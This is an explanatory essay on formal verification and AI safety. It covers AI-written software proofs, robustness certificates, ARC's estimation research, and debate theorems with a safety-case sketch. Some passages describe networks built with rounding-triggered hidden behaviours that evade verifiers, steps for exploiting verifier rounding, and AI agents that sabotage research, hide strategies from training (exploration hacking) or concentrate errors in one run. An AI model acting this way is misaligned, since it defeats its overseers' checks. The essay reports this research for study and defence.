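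Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs along the way. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

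Nobody needs to read those lines, but people still have to trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of the processor and of Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

The model of Linux covers only single-threaded programs that use a fixed amount of memory and contain all their own library code, which excludes most software in use. The theorems are also about RISC-V programs with extra checks compiled in, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors without the checks. A compiler bug that affects only x86 would therefore be an implementation gap. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Malte Leip (2026), of the security firm Zellic, has since announced a proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, but acknowledges that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

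Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, so it doesn't benefit users until the maintainers adopt the patch.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, a file server can let one customer open another's documents even though every memory access is valid. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs like this violate rules that developers leave implicit, and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Proving that a program has no such bugs requires someone to write the rules down.

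Even the model of the processor can contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, in 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in Sail's model of RISC-V, on which the proof relied. Rocq would still have accepted proofs based on that model if the bug had remained in it.

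The runtime, the supporting code that a compiled program depends on, can also contain bugs. Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip as guaranteed by Lean to be "entirely free of implementation bugs". According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a later test ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover, one of them in Lean's runtime. This AI-written program fits the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found.

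### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Lim and colleagues argue that the hard part of verification is now deciding what to prove. They consider a harness a poor specification because developers wrote it to feed random bytes to a library quickly. It usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that sequence.

They illustrate this with an invented library that lets a program open a block of data, read from it in pieces, and close it. The reading function should never return more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the block's total size. The harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. The whole block remains when that single read begins, so the mistake is harmless and the no-crash theorem is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will run 16 bytes past the end.

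Across 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the harness used an average of 22% of the functions that each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of calls, so that a theorem would cover every program that uses the library properly. They had AI agents write these harnesses for the 29 libraries and checked them by hand. The harnesses reached 89% of the functions on average, and testing with them exposed new bugs. Proving theorems about the new harnesses will be harder, because the prover must find a property that every call preserves, such as the reading position never passing the end of the data.

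Somebody also has to decide which sequences are legal. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large. For libraries like these, reading the specification would be the bottleneck even if the proof took no effort.

The problem gets worse when an AI model writes the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec*. One research team asked Claude for a mathematical model of the code that keeps copies of the database Etcd in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the academic paper on the underlying algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another test, a program that translates mathematics into Lean received the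 false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became a provable theorem.

Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that produced Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

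Testing can catch some of these errors. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents copied functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a different agent then reviewed the result. By November 2026 they had covered about 16% of the interpreter and produced 418 bug reports, around 55 of them about ordinary Python code that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Anthropic similarly ran 1.7 million random programs on both a proved interpreter for part of Python and the standard interpreter. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

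*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) urges people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they verified. Readers used to assume that a project like seL4 had proved something worthwhile, because the work took years, experts reviewed it closely, and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than those experts can review. A list of the properties proved at each level would also have shown VIPER's buyers that most of the proof was missing.

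### Verifying the software that runs a model

This kind of proof could help secure AI systems. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. It aims to block specific dangerous actions, such as a system copying data out without permission. (The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents.) Donaldson is working on a related project called Keystone, funded by the UK's research agency ARIA, to build verified software for serving language models to users.

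The central component of such software is the inference engine, the program that takes a network's parameters and a user's prompt and computes the network's output. Write W for the parameters, x for the prompt, f(W, x) for the output that the mathematical definition of the network gives, and E(W, x) for what the engine computes. A correctness theorem might say that

|E(W, x) − f(W, x)| ≤ ε for every W and every x of permitted size,

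where ε allows for rounding. Proving this would be harder than proving that a library doesn't crash. Engines run on graphics processors with thousands of threads, and the threads can interfere with one another through shared memory. Donaldson spent years building a tool to rule out such interference in programs for these processors, whereas OSS-Verify's model allows only one thread.

The theorem would rule out an engine that mixes up two users' conversations or silently corrupts the output, provided the specification covers many users at once. Testers could also examine the network on one verified engine and know that another verified engine would compute the same outputs to within 2ε.

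But the theorem holds for every W, whether the parameters belong to an honest model or one trained to lie. If the network as defined gives a harmful answer to some prompt, the verified engine will compute that answer correctly. A proof that the network behaves well would have to be about its particular parameters or the training that produced them. So far, proofs about particular networks cover much narrower properties.

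A proof of containment, by contrast, doesn't need to assume anything about the network's goals. A kernel like seL4 can keep even a hostile program inside its own memory, as the attackers on the helicopter found. The same theorem could apply to an AI agent, under the same assumptions about hardware and timing, but it would cover only the routes that the specification forbids. An agent with permission to send email could still send a colleague a convincing request to run code on another machine.

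## Certificates for trained neural networks

Most proofs about particular trained networks concern their vulnerability to small changes in input. An attacker can usually make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them, so people began to look for proofs, as they had in cryptography. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of a given image.

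### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate without analysing what the network computes. Their method works with a classifier of any size or design:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Have the network label each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

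The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the vote has the same winner for every image closer than

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB)),

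where F is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For instance, F(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

To see why, suppose there are only two labels, cat and dog, and 99% of the noisy copies are labeled cat. The other 1% could be anywhere, so the guarantee has to cover the worst case for any direction in which the attacker moves the image. The worst case is a network that switches from cat to dog at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path, 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. Moving the image by 0.5, which is one standard deviation, leaves the boundary 1.33 standard deviations away, and about 91% of the noisy copies are still labeled cat. Cat loses its majority only when the image reaches the boundary,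 at a distance of 1.16. For any other network that labels 99% of the original copies cat, the share labeled cat after the same move is at least as large.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious estimate, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8s, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

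Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. It was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. The classifier that did best at radius 3 correctly labeled only 44% of unaltered images, compared with 67% for the one that did best at 0.5.

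In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying. Newer results are harder to compare. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a certified accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, compared with 70% for the best earlier method it considers. But it measures distance differently, and it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation to the network.

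Certificates also take a lot of computing time. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images the original way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the votes.

A classifier in daily use can't take 100,000 votes on every image. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but gave no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change which label would win with unlimited votes, but may be able to make the vote close enough that the classifier keeps returning no label.

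### What counts as a small change

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change only one pixel completely, or 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture, each value changes by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

People regard pictures as the same after much larger changes than the certificates cover. Brightening a whole photograph by ten steps moves it a distance of about 15, five times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues reported. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, and the certificates don't cover that either.

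Certificates can also cover changes that matter. On a greyscale scan, a distance of 3 is enough to turn a 3 × 3 block of white pixels black, which could add a decimal point to a price. A classifier certified for a slightly larger distance would be guaranteed to give both prices the same label.

This specification gap exists because people want the label to depend on what a picture shows, but nobody has defined that mathematically, so researchers prove something about distances between lists of numbers. Better analysis of the vote would not extend the certificate beyond R, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change, some network with the same vote shares on the original image would change its winning label. A certificate for brightness or rotation therefore needs a different kind of noise or some knowledge of the network.

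The same problem arises outside images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. Its tests limit how much an attacker can change each feature of the traffic, while its certificates limit the total distance between the original and altered traffic. The paper acknowledges that these limits cover different sets of attacks.

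### When the verified network is not the one that runs

A neural network verifier is a program that analyses a network's arithmetic. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.1, and a neuron computes max(0, x − y) from two pixels with original values x = 0.7 and y = 0.2. After the attack, x is between 0.6 and 0.8 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the neuron's output is between 0.3 and 0.7. The verifier uses this range to calculate ranges for the next layer, and repeats this through to the final scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the network's label.

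Interval arithmetic usually gives wider ranges than necessary because it treats related values as independent. For example, if x lies in a range of width 0.2, it puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Exact verifiers avoid this by working through the possible cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. Soundness proofs normally assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. Adding the same numbers in a different order, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives 1.

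Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to find counterexamples to an exact verifier's certificates:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Change the pixels of that altered image at random by less than a millionth, until rounding errors tip the label over.

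They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the same network and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. All the altered images were within the certified distance.

Jia and Rinard warn that a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor, so verifying a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999 as a precaution guarantees nothing.

Someone who supplies the network can do far more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons that compute sums like 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ to a network for reading handwritten digits. Depending on the result, the network works normally or gives wrong answers. On one graphics processor set-up, one of these networks labelled 98% of digits correctly when it received ten images at a time, but only 0.1% when it received them one at a time, because the software then added the same numbers in a different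 order.

Szász and colleagues then gave five such networks to eight leading verifiers. Every verifier missed at least two of the planted behaviours. All eight missed one that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Another appears only when the computer adds numbers in an unusual order, and none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered it. A sound verifier for the running system should still have found it, since the order can vary with the hardware and from run to run.

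This is an implementation gap. More accurate arithmetic in the verifier would not close it, because the verifier would still be analyzing the real-number network instead of the one that runs. One remedy is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that rounding at each step removes any error and every computer gets the same result. Another is to fix the order and precision of every operation and have the verifier follow them exactly. A verified inference engine could guarantee that the computer follows them too.

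### Turning an explanation into a proof

A robustness certificate covers only the inputs close to one given input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs. The proofs use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's parameters what procedure it has learned.

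"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

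A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the network works. These transformers take a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Each step up in size multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output.

The network averages over its input, so in the list 10, 40, 60, 20, the 10 and 40 together can't distort its output more than the worse of the two would alone. If the network gives the right answer both when the first two numbers are 10s and when they are 40s, it also gives the right answer for the mixture. The proof therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Treating the weights as if they depended only on each number's size, and assuming the worst about whatever this leaves out, reduces the work further.

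| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Simplify the weights as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is a very good tradeoff, since it needs about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second but lowers the guarantee by 25 points, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

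Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to small errors that accumulate. When they simplified each matrix that determines the weights and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this cancellation. Such errors have more opportunities to grow in deeper networks.

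Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations than for guaranteeing safety. Gross and colleagues could prove better bounds with the same amount of computation when the networks were closer to the simplified description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations. A bound of 95.3% doesn't identify which 4.7% of inputs might go wrong, and the rare failures may be the ones that matter for alignment.

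### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to avoid the accumulation of worst cases by seeking heuristic estimates instead of proofs. These estimates assume that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. They must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means they never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

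The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the problem of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do. The sampling estimate for the whole range would be 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, since there is no known reason to favour even or odd, and the 1,000 results count only as information about those 1,000 numbers. The range contains about a billion numbers, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

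This caution is meant for networks that behave well whenever anyone tests them. A developer who tries a million inputs and sees no disaster has learned little about a disaster that happens once in a billion inputs. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such events from a network's parameters, and then train networks to make the estimate small.

Researchers can so far estimate a network's average output without running it if its parameters are random, as they are when training begins. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with normally distributed inputs and calculates the mean and spread of each layer's values from those of the layer before. A neuron in a wide network adds up many weakly related values, so its total is nearly normal. If the total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network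 then replaces negative values with 0, the average becomes about 0.40. Further terms, called cumulants, correct for departures from the normal distribution.

Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of width n and fixed depth, their method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², which is n times longer. The theorem requires ε to be at most about 1/n and the activation functions to be polynomials. Because the theorem is asymptotic, they also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer on real hardware. Its advantage was larger for rare events, where it sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% even though that probability was a hundred times too low for sampling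 to detect with the same amount of computation.

This theorem's guarantee covers only the estimator's average error over random networks, so the estimate for any particular network could be far off without warning. Training makes this much more likely, because it creates relationships between neurons that the method assumes are absent. ARC's researchers conjecture that every failure of a heuristic estimate has a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. But *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the estimates for random networks, calls the problem for trained ones "remarkably hard".

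Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, explains in *Returning to ARC* that the rate at which GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems can be measured, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. He thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

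### How large the networks are

Randomized smoothing works on far larger networks than other certification methods because it only needs to run them. Cohen and colleagues used a network with about 25 million parameters, and Carlini's team used networks with hundreds of millions. The theorem would also apply to today's largest models, but it only covers noise in numerical inputs, and it isn't obvious what adding a little noise to a sentence would mean.

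Methods that analyse the inside of a network have worked only on much smaller networks. In 2019 exact verifiers could handle at most about 100,000 neuron outputs, and only in networks trained to be easy to verify. Later verifiers are much faster because they run on graphics processors. The transformers with compact proofs have about 8,300 parameters each, and Wu and colleagues' test networks have about 330,000 parameters, all random.

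The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

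## The debate theorems and the safety case built on them

Theorems about debate concern how a network is trained, not its internal workings. They aim to show that, under the right rules, an AI system earns the most reward by answering correctly, even if the person giving the reward couldn't have checked the answer alone. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

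Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and training reinforces whatever made that debater win.

Suppose a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. After training, users can ask for the answer without holding a debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

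### A judge who checks one number

A debate can settle a question that is far too large for the judge to work through. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below 16 and says 7, when the answer is 6.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
2. She claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
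3. She claims 1 prime in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be false, so she can't avoid making another false claim. The judge only adds small numbers and checks one candidate at the end. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate would take a thousand splits, while the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

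The general theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate of polynomial length in which optimal play gives the right answer. Without a debate, such a judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. The theorem follows quickly from a textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game in which two players alternate moves and a fast program decides who won.

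The judge in the theorem is a program that never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. For large numbers, finding this out may be as hard as answering the original question.

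Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into a version of this problem at OpenAI when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes described it in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong part.

Her example uses a number x that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that x isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know it isn't. Alice claims x is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor x, which is the hard problem that RSA keys rely on for their security. If he picks an interval at random, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

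*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check each step and point to a wrong one. Alice can't use the ten intervals to hide a flaw, because writing out the full argument would mean testing every possible factor. An honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The number of human judgements is fixed, so someone training a model to write contracts would show human raters the same small number of sentences however long the contract is.

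The researchers also used Lean to check a version of the theorem for judges whose answers are partly random. But writing everything out takes a lot of work. A system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone questioned it.

### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets Alice argue step by step again, but makes Bob's job easier by no longer requiring him to find the flaw.

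1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Each round compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates imply about it. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the error and loses if she got it wrong. Later rounds count for more, and in the last round the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

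In the earlier example, suppose the smaller factor of x is equally likely to be in any of the ten intervals. Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She knows that her argument has a flaw, but she can't profit from Bob's uncertainty because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

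But Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. If x is prime, all ten claims are true and each of his estimates is only ten percentage points too low, yet together they still imply that x is certainly not prime. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the error in the conclusion is always at most ρ times the largest error in the estimates. For example, ρ is 10 when ten subclaims all have to be true and 1.5 when any two out of three are enough.

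The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can guarantee a certain minimum reward if her argument is stable and she knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that brings her average reward down to roughly that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Suppose each condition on the honest argument fails for at most 1% of questions. If training then reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob adapts to it, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument, so without stability the method is less useful but still safe.

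One way to get stable arguments is to back each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Three news reports that all rely on one witness would look like three independent pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on independence when arguments are built this way.

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong, as acknowledged in a footnote to the July 2026 revision. The original stability condition required errors to shrink from each level of the argument to the level above. The revised theorem allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, but the reward for honesty is then smaller.

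### What the guarantee costs

Suppose a debate has ten rounds, with three subclaims in each, and ρ is 1.5. The reward for honesty becomes noticeable after about 1.5¹⁰, or 58, debates. If Bob instead picked subclaims to challenge at random, it would take 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, debates. But if an argument has ten subclaims per round and needs all of them, it takes ten billion debates.

Bob's computing costs are a bigger worry. The proof limits the size of his strategy to about

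q × 2³^q × n × d² × ρ^(2d + 2) / ε²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round, d is the number of rounds, n is the length of the question in bits, and ε is the fraction of questions on which each condition may fail. With three subclaims, ten rounds, ρ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10¹³ × n, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Each step may involve running Alice's strategy. Bob may need far less than this, just as full-domain-hash signatures are probably much safer than their first proof showed. But at these sizes the bound is too weak to show that a developer could afford Bob.

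The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't provide a way to train him. It constructs his strategy by gradually correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant for.

| | Debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Fast program that never errs | Fixed source of judgements, possibly random | Fixed source of judgements |
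| Debaters' computing power | Unlimited | Polynomial for the honest one | Bob needs more than Alice, by the factor above |
| Stability | Not needed | Needed if judgements are random | Needed for useful answers |
| Play | Optimal | Honest debater follows a known strategy | Approximate equilibrium |
| Main cost | Debaters nobody can build | Writing out the whole argument | Bob's estimates |

### The safety case

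A safety case divides the broad claim that a system is safe enough into narrower claims, until each one rests on evidence such as a proof, a test result or an expert's analysis. It also lists defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the argument if true. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future AI systems above certain capability levels, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

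*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After perhaps twelve hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The sketch has four main claims, and much of the evidence for them is hypothetical.

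| Claim | Theorems and calculations | Tests and observations | Nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible | Good debaters of realistic size exist | Further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the agent isn't avoiding its best strategies |
| 2. An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete examination of the arguments | Trial debates and tests of the judge | Evidence that arguments are stable |
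| 3. The error rate stays low in use | None | Checks that developers retrain the agent often enough | |
| 4. So few errors can't do serious harm | The likely number of errors in one run | Analysis of how an agent might sabotage research | |

The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from people. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checking whether her reward falls, but they don't know how to rule it out. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main reason training might fail, which they describe as "mostly a hunch".

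For the second claim, the sketch uses a hypothetical computation M that explores every argument and counterargument and puts every final point to the judge. M would need far too much compute to run. The theorem is meant to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and other evidence is meant to show that M is usually right. The sketch was published a month before the prover-estimator paper, which was expected to supply the proof. A developer who used the 2025 theorem would have relied on a wrong proof for about a year.

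M could also be wrong. Some truths, such as which experiment is worth running, may be hard to defend by deduction. A dishonest debater might define a word differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final point would miss it. Some debate protocols catch this by questioning a debater about several parts of the argument, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

The third and fourth claims are more practical. Developers keep running debates about the agent's actions after deployment and retraining it on the results. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and gets an average of one wrong. Sabotage that needs twenty errors then looks very unlikely. But the theorem limits only the average. Over a thousand runs, the same rate allows a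 thousand errors, and a scheming agent could make all of them in one run. The argument therefore also depends on retraining often enough to interrupt such a run.

Because the argument rests on performance in training, Buhl and colleagues call it an asymptotic guarantee. The theorems describe the equilibrium that training should approach but not how close a particular system has come, so the first claim has to establish that separately. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

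### Testing the judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, so details of the protocol matter a great deal even in a very simple game.

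*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested people on reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one expert, who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while weaker models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time.

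In these experiments, the judge's only handicap was not having the text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this an artificial barrier, and most of the positive results depend on it. A judge without the document can rely on quotations from it, but nothing similar helps a judge who can't follow an argument. Buhl and colleagues found that the benefit had not carried over to tests where judges and debaters had more equal access to information.

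*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests debate in a setting closer to its intended use. In five experiments with 507 people, judges considered ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. The paper also reports that the benefit transferred to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data provide no evidence of a real improvement.

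More than 40 experiments with weaker AI judges showed no such improvement. This matters for the safety case because humans could not judge every training debate, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and must decide how to reward the answer.

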